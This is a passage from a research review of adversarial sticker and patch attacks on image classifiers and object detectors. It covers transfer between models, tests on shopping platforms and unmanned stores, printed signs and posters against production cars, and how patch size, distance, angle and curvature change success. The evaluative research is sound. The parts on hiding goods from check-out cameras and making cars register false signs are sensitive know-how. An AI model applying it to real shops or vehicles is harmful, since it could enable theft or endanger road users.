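| Liu and colleagues | Unaltered seed | Region the network uses | 4% | 23% (ImageNet) |
| Liu and colleagues | PS-GAN | Region the network uses | 86% | 71% (ImageNet) |
| Doan and colleagues | Random colours | Lower right | 18% | 18% (CIFAR10) |
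| Doan and colleagues | Ordinary flowers | Lower right | 16% | 13% (CIFAR10) |

Neither signs nor objects consistently ranked higher. Results for signs were much better in two rows and somewhat worse in two others, and the largest difference comes from an attack with a fixed patch position.

For large patches on ImageNet, position matters much less. Doan and colleagues put one flower in nine places on all 50,000 validation pictures, and the flower produced the target label, "conch", in 92% to 97% of them. They don't report the same test on GTSRB, so the weak corner attack on signs could be due to the small patch, the tight cropping or the signs themselves.

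### Small patches that leave the object uncovered

A sticker on a microwave covers part of it, but if a patch can work without touching the object, hiding the object's features can't be the reason. Karmon and colleagues tested whether one can, using ImageNet pictures and Inception-v3, the classifier in the microwave and mug trials. They put patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, near the corners of 299 by 299 pictures to avoid the main object. They didn't test any road-sign dataset.

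Their program raises the target label's score and lowers the original label's score at the same time. When it made a patch for one picture and one position, the target became the top label in 91% of about 100 trials. But shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence, and moving it to another picture also made it fail. The patches' colour values also went beyond the range an image file can store, so nobody could have printed them.

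Karmon and colleagues then computed patches to work on many pictures, choosing a random picture from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. When restricted to valid colours, these patches produced the target label in 74.1% of trials on 100 new pictures. They worked far better on new pictures than the fragile version did, which shows how much an attacker gains by averaging over pictures from the start. The patches didn't have to survive rotation, rescaling or printing, which helps explain why they could be so much smaller than Brown and colleagues' patches.

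The same patches worked much better on some objects than others. Across 14 targets, the classifier gave the target label an average score of 0.74 on pictures of bananas, 0.64 on washing machines and dishrags, and 0.04 on hatchets. With only 100 test pictures, each class average can rest on very few, so the hatchet may just have been an unusually clear picture. The target mattered about as much as the object. On the washing machine, the "baseball" patch scored 0.98 and the "volcano" patch 0.07. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a small patch can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape.

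They also doubt that patches work by being more salient than everything else. They calculated which pixels would have to change to undo each error, then checked whether the most active region overlapped the patch. The two overlapped in at most 5.4% of cases, which fits Dutta and Zhang's later Grad-CAM results.

### Finished patches on new pictures and new models

Universal patches, which researchers have also tried on shop goods, can work on new pictures when the model stays the same. Doan and colleagues computed flower patches using only 100 ImageNet pictures. On the 50,000 validation pictures, four of these patches made the model output their target labels 94% to 95% of the time.

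A patch loses much more of its effect when the model changes. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published 10 patches so that other researchers could test models without computing their own. Each patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or about 5%. They computed the patches jointly on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. Most of the patches are meant to make a model label the image as a household item, such as "cup", "plate", "soap dispenser" or "cellular phone", regardless of what object it shows.

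Pintor and colleagues pasted every patch into the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures and tested 127 models. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Used to compute the patches | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
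| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception-v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Most accurate model listed, trained on extra data | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The patches still lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 points on the three ordinary networks not used to compute them. These networks gave the target label for at most 10.6% of pictures, so the attacker had little control over the errors. Three networks trained to resist faint changes to the whole image lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy and almost never gave the target label.

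Some of that lost accuracy must come from covering part of the picture. Pintor and colleagues tested random patches to check this, but they published the comparison only as plots, without numerical results. With random patches, a model's accuracy was almost linearly related to its clean accuracy. The relationship was looser with computed patches, so some models were more vulnerable than their clean accuracy would suggest.

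Other controls don't settle how much damage a random patch does. In tests by Doan and colleagues, random colours covering a fifth of the picture added only about four points of error on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but those patches sat in a corner. The *ImageNet-Patch* patches lie nearer the middle, and the seeds in the PS-GAN study lowered accuracy by 20 points while covering only 1.5% of the picture. The targeted rates are therefore the better measure of what carried over.

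The flowers can also lose much of their effect on other networks. One that Doan and colleagues computed on SqueezeNet fooled that network 99% of the time but caused errors in only 36% of pictures on WideResNet50. Ordinary flowers caused errors in about 30% of pictures in their control test, which may have used a different network. Flowers computed on WideResNet50 transferred better, with success rates above 60% on other networks.

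Patches seem to transfer between networks better on road signs than on other objects. Liu and colleagues computed patches on each of seven sign networks and tried them on the others. No network kept more than 37.5% accuracy. Patches computed on VGG16 cut VY's accuracy to 1.6%, while those computed on VY itself cut it to 12.5%. Road-sign classifiers may be more alike than general ones because they learn a few fixed designs. But Liu and colleagues' method, PS-GAN, also covers the most important part of each sign, while Pintor and colleagues placed their patches at random, so the stronger transfer could be due to the kind of object, the position of the patch, or both.

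### A sign patch on a household object

None of these experiments tested a patch computed for a road sign on a household object with a general classifier. Rao and colleagues and Doan and colleagues used the same method on signs and objects but computed new patches for each dataset. Liu and colleagues came slightly closer by giving their generator kinds of sign and scrawl that it hadn't seen in training. They show a couple of successes but don't report a success rate, and they put the patches on other signs, not household objects.

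The results on transfer suggest that the original stop-sign sticker would do little on a microwave beyond hiding part of the door, because both the object and the model would be different. An ImageNet model also couldn't output the sticker's target label, "Speed Limit 45", because ImageNet has no such class. This prediction comes from separate experiments, and the sticker might still cause more errors than a blank one.

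A simulation could test the same classifier on both signs and household objects. Researchers could compute a patch to make the classifier label ImageNet's "street sign" pictures as something else, such as "phone", then paste it into pictures of microwaves and mugs. For comparison, they would need a patch computed for each of those objects, one computed on all kinds of pictures, and one of random colours. If the street-sign patch worked as well on microwaves as the patch computed for them, a finished sticker could carry over from signs to household objects. If it worked no better than random colours, only the method of computing patches would carry over.

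## Stickers tested against shop and car systems in use

Companies rarely publish the image-recognition models in their products, so an attacker has to design a pattern against another model and rely on it transferring to the product. Researchers have tried this with household goods on shopping platforms and with road signs in front of production cars. Some printed patterns fooled products in use, but the tests differ too much for their success rates to show whether signs or household goods are easier to attack.

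### One patch for 200 products

At an automatic check-out, cameras photograph the shopping and a model identifies the items to charge for. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to make a single small patch that would cause errors on almost any product. Goods in shops often carry tags and brand stickers already, so the patch would hardly stand out. The lead author, Aishan Liu, had also led the work on PS-GAN, the patch generator tested on a speed-limit sign.

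The team computed the patch against ResNet-152, using RPC, a dataset of 83,739 pictures covering 200 grocery products, including milk, gum, desserts and instant drinks. Of those pictures, 53,739 show one product by itself. The patch covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 512-by-512 picture, or about 0.4% of the image.

The method starts from "hard examples", which are pictures that the network mislabels or labels with low confidence. They lie close to the boundary between classes, where a small change can flip the label. Because image networks rely heavily on texture, the program blends the textures of 200 hard examples into one picture. It measures texture with a Gram matrix:

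$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here Fᵢₖ is how strongly filter i in one layer of the network responds at position k. Gᵢⱼ is large when filters i and j respond in the same places. Since the sum covers all positions, the Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they are. The program adjusts the blended picture until its Gram matrix resembles those of the hard examples and the network's probabilities are spread widely over the classes. It then keeps the pixels that contribute most to the network's output, which form the starting pattern for the patch.

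To train this pattern, the team used "class prototypes" instead of photographs. A prototype is a synthetic picture that the network scores as an especially clear example of one class. For class t, the program looks for the picture x that minimises:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c\neq t}\max\big(0,\;10-S_t(x)+S_c(x)\big)$$

S with a subscript is the network's raw score for a class, before it becomes a probability, and C is the number of classes. If class t scores 12 and another class scores 5, the gap is 7 and the penalty is 3. A gap of 10 or more has no penalty.

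The program then pastes the patch onto the prototypes and changes its colours to reduce the following difference, where I′ is a patched prototype:

$$P(t\mid I')-\max_{c\neq t}P(c\mid I')$$

If the true class has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0.2, the difference is 0.5. Once the difference falls below zero, the network gives a wrong label. The attack is untargeted. As in EOT, the program averages over random rotations and distortions.

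In digital tests, the finished patch, whose training started from blended textures, cut ResNet-152's accuracy to 5.42%. The same training cut accuracy only to 17.67% when it started from a white square and to 16.11% when it started from a single hard example. Training on prototypes required less data. A patch trained on 1,000 prototypes cut accuracy to 6.51%, about the same as one trained on 2,000 product photographs, while one trained on 1,000 photographs cut it to 12.43%.

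### RP2 on groceries

Liu and colleagues also ran three earlier methods on these products: Brown and colleagues' patch, PS-GAN and RP2. To test transfer across objects, they trained each patch on only 100 of the 200 products and measured accuracy on products not used to train it. They tested transfer across models separately, by computing patches on ResNet-152 and trying them on three other networks. The table shows how much accuracy remained, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

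| Method | New products, ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard examples and prototypes | 7.23% | 22.24% | 31.68% | 73.72% |
| PS-GAN | 31.62% | 51.26% | 49.39% | 74.69% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 40.28% | 56.19% | 51.11% | 73.82% |
| RP2 | 60.87% | 73.52% | 68.27% | 81.25% |

RP2 did worst in every column, but Eykholt and colleagues designed it for a different task, fooling a model about one object at a time. It did that in 67% to 100% of still photographs of a stop sign, a microwave and a mug. The 60.87% shows that an RP2 patch made from pictures of many products is a poor universal patch, but it is little evidence of how well an RP2 sticker computed for one milk carton would work on that carton.

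The comparison may also favor the new method because Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. They kept those methods' original settings, which other teams had chosen for other tasks, and fixed the patch at a very small size. However, they gave the rival methods more training pictures, 10,000 photographs compared with 3,000 prototypes for the new method.

The new method's results varied far more between models than between products. Its patch transferred best to ResNet-101, which is closely related to the network used to compute the patch. It did no better than Brown and colleagues' patch on VGG-16. A patch that works on nearly every product can therefore be much less effective against an unfamiliar model, which is what an attacker faces in a commercial system.

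### Four products on Taobao and JD

Liu and colleagues ran their camera test on Taobao and JD, two large Chinese shopping platforms that can recognise products in photographs. Neither is a check-out system, but the team considered the task similar.

They photographed four products from five angles, up to 30 degrees to either side, and at four distances from 30 cm to 1 metre, for a total of 80 pictures. Taobao labelled all 80 correctly and JD labelled 95% correctly. They then printed the patch, stuck it on the products and took the photographs again. Accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. One platform labelled a plastic cup as aluminium foil.

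The patch was computed without access to either platform's model, so the results are evidence that a printed sticker attack can transfer across models. But the team reports no photographed trial with a blank sticker, so some of the errors may have come from the sticker covering part of the packaging.

There are also no separate results for each product. With 20 pictures per product, Taobao's 35 errors could mean that the patch worked in a little under half the views of all four products, or in nearly every view of two products and no views of the other two. In the second case, the rate would depend mainly on which products the team chose.

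A second test on Taobao used four items that weren't among the 200 products in the dataset. With the patch attached, Taobao labelled 42 of 64 pictures (65.63%) correctly. The team doesn't report how Taobao did on these items without the patch. If it would have recognised all of them, as it did in the first test, the patch caused errors in about a third of the pictures.

This second test is the closest anyone has come to showing that a finished sticker can work on new household goods and an unknown model at the same time. However, it involved only four items, and the attacker could not choose which wrong label the model gave. No one appears to have repeated either test, and both platforms have probably changed their models since 2020.

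### A test shop and cloud services

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* describes a more realistic shop, although the researchers trained the object detector themselves. They placed real snacks, model fruit and printed patches on a shelf in front of a webcam and recorded 150 frames for each condition. Unlike the Taobao and JD tests, theirs included a control, a patch of random noise. With that patch, the detector labelled the product correctly in all but four frames for a snack and all but two for a fruit.

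The computed patches hid snacks from the detector in 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%, but made it report a particular wrong product in only about 10% of frames for either kind. Changing the label is the closest equivalent to making a classifier identify a microwave as a phone. It is harder than hiding the product because the detector has to keep its box around the object while its confidence in the wrong class rises from almost zero to above its confidence in the true one. A shoplifter would only need to hide the product, but someone trying to pay a cheaper item's price would need to change the label.

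Success varied widely by target label, which the averages don't show. Some targets worked on several products and others on none. In digital tests, similar targets were weak on two detectors with different designs, so the weakness may come partly from the products' appearance or the training pictures.

Those photographed tests used white-box attacks. When the researchers computed snack patches on one detector, Faster R-CNN, and applied them digitally to another, YOLOv5, the patches changed the label to the target at most 1.3% of the time, compared with about 18% for patches computed on YOLOv5 itself. The hiding rate fell from about 91% to 50%, while random noise had a hiding rate of 34%. The patches mostly lost control over the label in transfer, as did those that Pintor and colleagues tested on ImageNet models.

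A patch that hides an item from the camera matters more in a shop that relies on cameras alone, because there is no weight sensor that could detect the item leaving the shelf. According to the same study, Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors in its unmanned shops with ordinary colour cameras in 2023 to cut costs.

Recent tests on cloud image-labelling services have used altered image files, not stickers. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 pictures submitted to Baidu's object-recognition service, where the aim was to make the top three answers wrong. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes tests on a Baidu service that recognises over 100,000 categories. The researchers used Inception-v3, the classifier from the microwave and mug trials, to compute changes to 60 pictures, then submitted the altered pictures to Baidu. Their success rate was at least five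 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods, even when the correct label had to drop out of the top five. This stricter rule makes it less likely that a near-synonym counts as an error.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) reports an attack that lowered Google Cloud Vision's and Amazon Rekognition's confidence in the correct class, sometimes to zero. The published examples don't give a success rate.

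These attacks can change pixels anywhere in the picture, including the background, and the altered file reaches the service without the printing and photographing that weaken subtle changes. Attackers can also send a cloud service a series of altered files, using the result for each to improve the next. With a sticker, they would have to print and photograph every new version. The cloud tests show that commercial general classifiers were still vulnerable in 2025, but not that a sticker on a mug would fool one.

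### Printed signs and production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They used their own classifiers to compute grey patterns that covered a whole speed-limit sign and looked like wear or sun damage.

Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the team first showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen. They photographed the screen from various positions and ran the pictures through a classifier that they hadn't used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it recognised the clean sign. The team then chose a smaller set of these by hand to print and place around a test track.

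A production car then drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled its sign-recognition system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. These designs had been carefully selected, though, and unselected ones would probably have done much worse. The team had initially expected fewer than 5% of its attacks to transfer.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a success if the car reported the target speed or if the recognition system froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car didn't react, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. Researchers trying to hide a sign would count that same result as a success.

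*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a broader test of three published attacks, including the version of RP2 made for object detectors, on four commercial cars. The attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 30 combinations tested (6.67%), a much lower rate than the same kinds of attack had achieved on researchers' own models.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered signs. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it keeps that result even if it fails to detect the sign in later frames. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the car register a false one. Suppose the car analyses n frames as it approaches, and the attack works in each frame with probability p, independently of the others. If one recognition is enough for the system to remember a sign, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

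$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

Over 20 frames, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame keeps it hidden throughout only 12% of approaches. An attack with a 10% chance of making a false sign appear in each frame succeeds at least once in 88% of approaches. The real chances would be less extreme because neighbouring frames look alike, but a system that remembers the signs it detects would still be more vulnerable to false signs than to hidden ones.

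In the original RP2 videos, the attack would have fooled a car that took a majority vote over the frames. A car that instead remembered the first sign it recognised could have kept "Stop" if the stickers failed in one early frame, or "Speed Limit 45" if they worked.

Memory may not be the only reason so few combinations succeeded. The cars' cameras, training data and detection thresholds could differ from those of the models used to compute the attacks. The researchers could see how each car reacted but not what its model had detected in each frame, so they couldn't separate these causes. Morgulis and colleagues had the same problem when the car's recognition system froze. They could read its output from the car's internal network but had no access to its camera feed, and they never found out why.

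### False signs in a 2025 test

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a much higher success rate on cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design a poster that a detector will recognise as a particular sign but most people won't. The researchers printed posters 60 cm square and drove two commercial cars past them ten times in each scenario, moving the car away from the site after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of all runs.

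DiffSign's 97% and the earlier 6.67% measure different things, so they don't conflict. The 97% is the share of drives past a poster in which a false sign appeared, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations, including attempts to hide real signs, in which an attack succeeded. The cars may also have been different models. DiffSign's posters are separate objects, so the result doesn't show that a few stickers on a real stop sign would fool the same cars.

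DiffSign, the newer attack, also works better on detectors it wasn't computed on. In digital tests, an older method fooled YOLOv3, the detector it was computed on, in 98.6% of pictures, but its success rate was at most 20.4% on each of seven others. DiffSign was computed on YOLOv5 and had success rates of 42% to 100% on the other detectors. An older attack could therefore fail on a car because the car uses a different model, even if the car's system has no memory.

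A car may recognise a poster as a sign without changing how it drives. In a driving simulator, the DiffSign poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older poster never did. The researchers attribute the difference to how far away each poster could be recognised. In their outdoor comparison, YOLOv3 recognised the older poster only from about 15 metres but the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres, which gives a car more time to react.

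### What a success rate measures in each system

The table shows how much the unit of measurement varies between the tests on commercial systems.

| System | Printed pattern | One trial | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Patch on four products | One photograph | Any wrong label | 44% |
| JD | Patch on four products | One photograph | Any wrong label | 45% (5% without the patch) |
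| One car, 2019 | Selected whole-sign patterns | One printed design | Target speed shown or system frozen | About 40% |
| Four cars, 2024 | Three published attacks | One combination | Real sign hidden or false sign shown | 6.67% |
| Two cars, 2025 | Posters made by an image generator | One drive past | False sign shown | 97% |

The similarity between the 44% on Taobao and the 40% for the car in 2019 is a coincidence. Taobao returned one result for each photograph, whereas the car's system had to find the sign, track it as it grew larger and determine whether to report it. The researchers saw only the final result of that process.

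Suppose a pattern affected a road sign exactly as the patch affected the groceries, working in 44% of frames. Its success against a car could then depend on the attacker's goal. In the simple memory model with 20 independent frames, it would almost never hide a real sign for the whole approach, but it would almost always make the car register a false one.

Tests on whole products are the best evidence of what a shopper or driver would experience, because they include every camera setting and safeguard the manufacturer has added. But when a sticker fails against a car's system and works on a milk carton, the reason could be the object, the classifier, the detector or the memory. Finding out which would require the manufacturer's frame-by-frame detections and scores, or a test of the sign and the carton on the same classifier without the rest of the system.

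## How the object and the view change a sticker's effect

A sticker may appear too small, too slanted or too dim in a picture to affect the label. Any of these problems could make one object harder to attack than another, even with the same model. To test such effects, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory pasted patches into ImageNet pictures and classified them all with the same model, ResNet-50, changing one condition at a time. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) summarise the work in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* and call a patch's size "a driving factor" in its success.

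Several other experiments used object detectors. Distance, angle and lighting change how a printed pattern looks in a picture regardless of which model processes it, so these experiments are useful evidence about what weakens a pattern. But their success rates don't carry over to classifiers, because the attacker usually wants a detector to miss the object rather than mislabel it.

### The sticker's share of the picture

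*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020), the full study behind the summary, tested how success changes with the share of the picture a patch covers. It used patches for 100 target labels, each pasted at random positions into 512 pictures. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side was less than 30% of the picture's side, or 9% of its area. Patches computed at large sizes also withstood shrinking better than small ones withstood enlarging. Fendley and colleagues think a larger patch relies less on individual pixels, so more of its pattern survives shrinking.

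Detectors show the same trend on road signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. Their software adds a digital patch to each sign, adjusted to the sign's angle and lighting. They computed one patch for each class of sign, with full access to the detector. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

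| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

According to Hingun and colleagues, earlier physical attacks on stop-sign detectors succeeded so often because their stickers were about as large as the two-patch version.

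The evidence supports the prediction that larger stickers work better, against both classifiers and detectors. Some of the gain may come from hiding more of the object. But Drenkow and colleagues report that large, semi-transparent patches can get around the size limit, which suggests that a pattern can work by covering a wide area without hiding everything beneath it.

### How much of the frame the object fills

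A sticker's share of the picture depends on two other shares:

$$\frac{\text{sticker}}{\text{picture}}=\frac{\text{sticker}}{\text{object}}\times\frac{\text{object}}{\text{picture}}$$

Suppose a square sticker covers 20% of a road sign, and the sign fills 80% of a tightly cropped picture. The sticker then covers 16% of the picture, and its side is 40% as long as the picture's. A square sticker covering 20% of a microwave that fills a quarter of a kitchen photograph covers only 5% of the picture, and its side is 22% as long as the picture's. Only the sign's sticker is above the 30% level at which Fendley and colleagues saw success drop. However, that level applies to patches meant to work on any picture, and a sticker computed for one microwave could work at a smaller size.

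This could make household objects harder to attack in ordinary use, but it probably doesn't explain the original microwave result. At 20 feet, a phone camera with a 65-degree field of view captures a scene nearly 8 metres wide. If the team hadn't cropped or zoomed the photograph, the microwave would have been only about 12 pixels tall in Inception-v3's input, too small for the model to recognise reliably. The model apparently recognised the clean microwave in every view, so the team probably did crop or zoom, despite the supplement's "uncropped" label.

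*AdvScene* tested how zooming affects attacks on three general classifiers. The researchers reconstructed 59 scenes of everyday objects in 3D from photographs, digitally attached a patch to each object and rendered the scenes from new views. Zooming in raised the targeted success rate until the rate levelled off or the frame cut out too much of the surroundings. This supports the idea that framing affects the attack by changing the patch's size in the image. The object's share of the frame could plausibly have a separate effect, but this experiment didn't test that because zooming enlarges the patch and the object together.

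### Distance and lost detail

Moving the camera twice as far away cuts the sticker's area in the picture to a quarter. It can also blur fine detail, because each camera pixel averages colour over a larger patch of the surface. Both effects should weaken the attack.

The most relevant photographs come from a trial in *AdvScene*, which used a vision transformer as the classifier. The researchers printed a targeted patch for each of seven objects: three road signs, a binder, a book, a laptop and an envelope. They took an average of about 305 pictures of each object. The table shows how often the printed patches made the classifier output the target label.

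| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 m or more | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

At nearly head-on angles, distance made little difference up to 3 metres, but beyond that the success rate fell by more than half. The table combines all seven objects, so it doesn't show whether the signs and the household items differed.

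A sticker's range also depends on the distances its maker planned for. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated flat patches at different distances from a camera, again with ResNet-50. For the five easiest target labels, patches computed at a single distance of 7 units succeeded 31% of the time on average across the test range, compared with 67% for patches computed for distances from 4 to 10 units. Even within the range they were computed for, patches worked better when they appeared larger.

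Printed patches also become less effective against person detectors as distance grows. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 types of printed patch. They report that average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, though the distances they list are 3, 6 and 9 metres. Average precision rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms, so a higher score means a weaker attack.

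In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with detectors. They displayed patches on a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres away. The patches' effect tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps. The detector's confidence also fell with distance when the screen was blank or showed random noise, so the patch isn't necessarily the reason a detector misses a person at 9 metres.

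Bagley and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of detail by making patches from larger blocks of uniform colour. These patches beat an older, finer-grained design at most distances. They also cut average precision further in digital tests, to between 16% and 22%, compared with 25% for the older design. Some of their advantage may therefore be unrelated to distance.

Lost detail could explain part of the microwave's result but not the mug's. If a phone camera took the pictures at 4,000 pixels wide, the microwave at 20 feet would be about 120 pixels tall before resizing, well below the 299 that Inception-v3 uses. A stop sign at 40 feet would be nearly 200 pixels tall, far more than the 32 that LISA-CNN uses. The mug at 32 inches would be over 400 pixels tall, so the camera should have recorded enough detail for Inception-v3. Yet the mug sticker failed in four of the six views at 24 inches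 or more. Poor focus could have caused these failures, or the team could have used too few distant views when computing the sticker.

The evidence supports distance as a cause of failure for both classifiers and detectors. Lost detail is plausibly a separate cause from smaller size, but these tests don't isolate its effect.

### Viewing angle

A sticker looks narrower from the side, so success should fall as the angle grows. Lennon and colleagues measured this with a score that averages the success rate over a whole range of angles:

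$$\mathrm{mAST}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b S_c(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

S_c(φ) is the success rate at angle φ for a patch aimed at label c, C is the set of target labels, and a and b are the ends of the range of angles. Over a 180-degree range, a patch that always worked within 60 degrees of head-on and never outside that would score 0.67.

For the five easiest targets, patches computed only for head-on views scored 0.34, while patches computed for angles up to 60 degrees scored 0.52. Success still dropped steeply at around 60 degrees and was almost always zero by 70.

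In the close-up photographs in *AdvScene*, the success rate fell even earlier, from 62.6% near head-on to 0.2% at 45 degrees or more. At 1 to 3 metres, the widest angles had the highest success rate, most likely because different objects contributed different numbers of pictures to each group, so a few strong patches could have dominated the widest-angle group. The researchers also tried to predict the close-up results by digitally warping each patch and pasting it over a rendered picture of the clean object. This method predicted 59.9% success at 45 degrees or more, where the printed patches almost never worked.

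Detector trials also mostly showed stronger effects when the camera was closer to head-on. The defences that Zheng and colleagues tested did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on. The patches that Bagley and colleagues tested generally had less effect at wider angles, but some still had a strong effect at 45 degrees.

The evidence supports the prediction for wide angles. But wide angles can't explain the failures with the microwave and the mug, because the team photographed those objects from no more than 15 degrees to the side.

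Rotating a sticker like a steering wheel doesn't change its shape or area, but it can still make the attack fail. In simulations by Lennon and colleagues, patches computed only in an upright position failed as soon as they were rotated. For the five easiest targets, they scored 0.08 over a full circle, compared with 0.81 for patches computed at every rotation. But for moderately difficult targets, computing patches at every rotation lowered the success rate in the upright position from nearly 100% to between 40% and 80%. Fendley and colleagues found the same trade-off and suggest that different parts of the pattern compete when it must work at many rotations.

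Rotation could matter more for household objects than for signs. A stop sign stays upright on its post, but a book or a mug may lie at any angle, so a sticker designed to work at all of them may be less effective at its best angle. Simulations support the effect of rotation, but the difference between signs and household objects is plausible and untested.

### Flat and curved surfaces

A sticker on a mug curves away from the camera at its edges. To see how much width this costs, take a sticker 6.3 cm wide and a cylinder 8 cm across, about the size of a mug. The sticker wraps a quarter of the way round. If the camera is far enough away for perspective to be negligible, the sticker's apparent width after a turn of θ is:

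$$W_{\text{flat}}=w\cos\theta,\qquad W_{\text{mug}}=R\big[\sin(\min(\theta+\beta,\,90^\circ))-\sin(\theta-\beta)\big]$$

Here w is the sticker's real width, R is the cylinder's radius and β is half the angle that the sticker wraps around, in this case 45 degrees. The cap at 90 degrees removes any part that has turned out of sight.

| Turn | Flat sign: width still visible | Mug: width still visible | Mug: sticker's share of the mug's visible width |
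|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 90% | 71% |
| 15° | 97% | 87% | 68% |
| 30° | 87% | 78% | 61% |
| 60° | 50% | 47% | 37% |

Even when the sticker faces the camera, the mug's curve makes it look 10% narrower than a flat one. As the mug and the sign turn, their stickers narrow at almost the same rate. At 60 degrees, a sixth of the mug's sticker is hidden around the side, but the rest faces the camera more directly, on average, than a flat sticker would.

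Two other differences may matter more. When a sign is seen at an angle, it and its sticker look narrower by the same proportion, so the sticker's share of the sign stays the same. A mug looks equally wide from every side, so turning it replaces the sticker with bare mug and may bring the handle into view. The mug's curve also squeezes the pattern unevenly. After a 30-degree turn, the pattern appears at 97% of its real width near one edge of the sticker and 26% near the other. A program that designs patterns only for flat stickers wouldn't account for this.

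None of this explains why the mug sticker failed at longer distances. A 15-degree turn reduces the sticker's visible width by only 3%, and up to 16 inches away, Inception-v3 gave the attacker's label higher confidence at 15 degrees than head-on. The calculation also covers only visible width, which is not enough to predict the label.

Experiments with other curved objects suggest that an attacker can compensate for an object's curve. The pattern on the 3D-printed turtle, which was curved all over, produced the attacker's label in 82% of photographs because the program had rendered the turtle's actual shape in thousands of poses. In the lens-sticker trial, the mug had the lowest success rate even though its curve couldn't distort a pattern on the lens. However, its target label was also different.

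*Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) comes closer to a direct comparison, but it used a person detector. The researchers rendered patterns on 3D human bodies from 21 angles within 10 degrees of head-on. Patterns computed for the body's shape hid people more often than patterns computed as flat patches. The result supports modelling the surface in advance, but it doesn't compare the same sticker on a flat board and on a cylinder. Curvature is therefore a plausible cause of weaker attacks on mugs, but the mug trial didn't test it.

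Gloss could also interfere, since a reflected lamp may replace part of the pattern with white. On a glazed mug, reflections fall mainly around a matt paper sticker, but a glossy sticker also has them on the pattern itself. *AdvScene* lists surface reflectance among the factors its tests leave out. The microwave and mug trials didn't vary it, so gloss remains a plausible but untested explanation of their results.

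### Position on the object

Fendley and colleagues tested whether a patch works better when it covers the parts of an object that a classifier relies on. They pasted patches on the most important region of each picture, on the least important region or at random, using the gradient of the true label's score to measure importance. Covering the most important region gave only a slight gain, which wasn't statistically significant. Patches generally did best when the team placed them by the same rule in testing as when computing them, and patches computed for random positions worked nearly as well anywhere.

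This seems to conflict with the road-sign simulations, in which a small patch fixed near a corner of a tightly cropped picture usually failed. But a large patch computed to work anywhere benefits less from a good position. For such patches on ImageNet pictures, the evidence contradicts the idea that success depends on covering the most important region, but it supports an effect of position for small patches on cropped signs.

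The claim that a mug or a stop sign has its own weak regions is plausible but untested. Testing it would require moving one sticker around one object. Hingun and colleagues list the patch's position among the most important factors in their road-sign tests, but those tests used detectors.

### Lighting

Dim light reduces the contrast of a printed pattern, and haze or glare can lighten its dark areas. Hingun and colleagues approximate both effects with two numbers for each sign:

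$$P'=\alpha P+\beta$$

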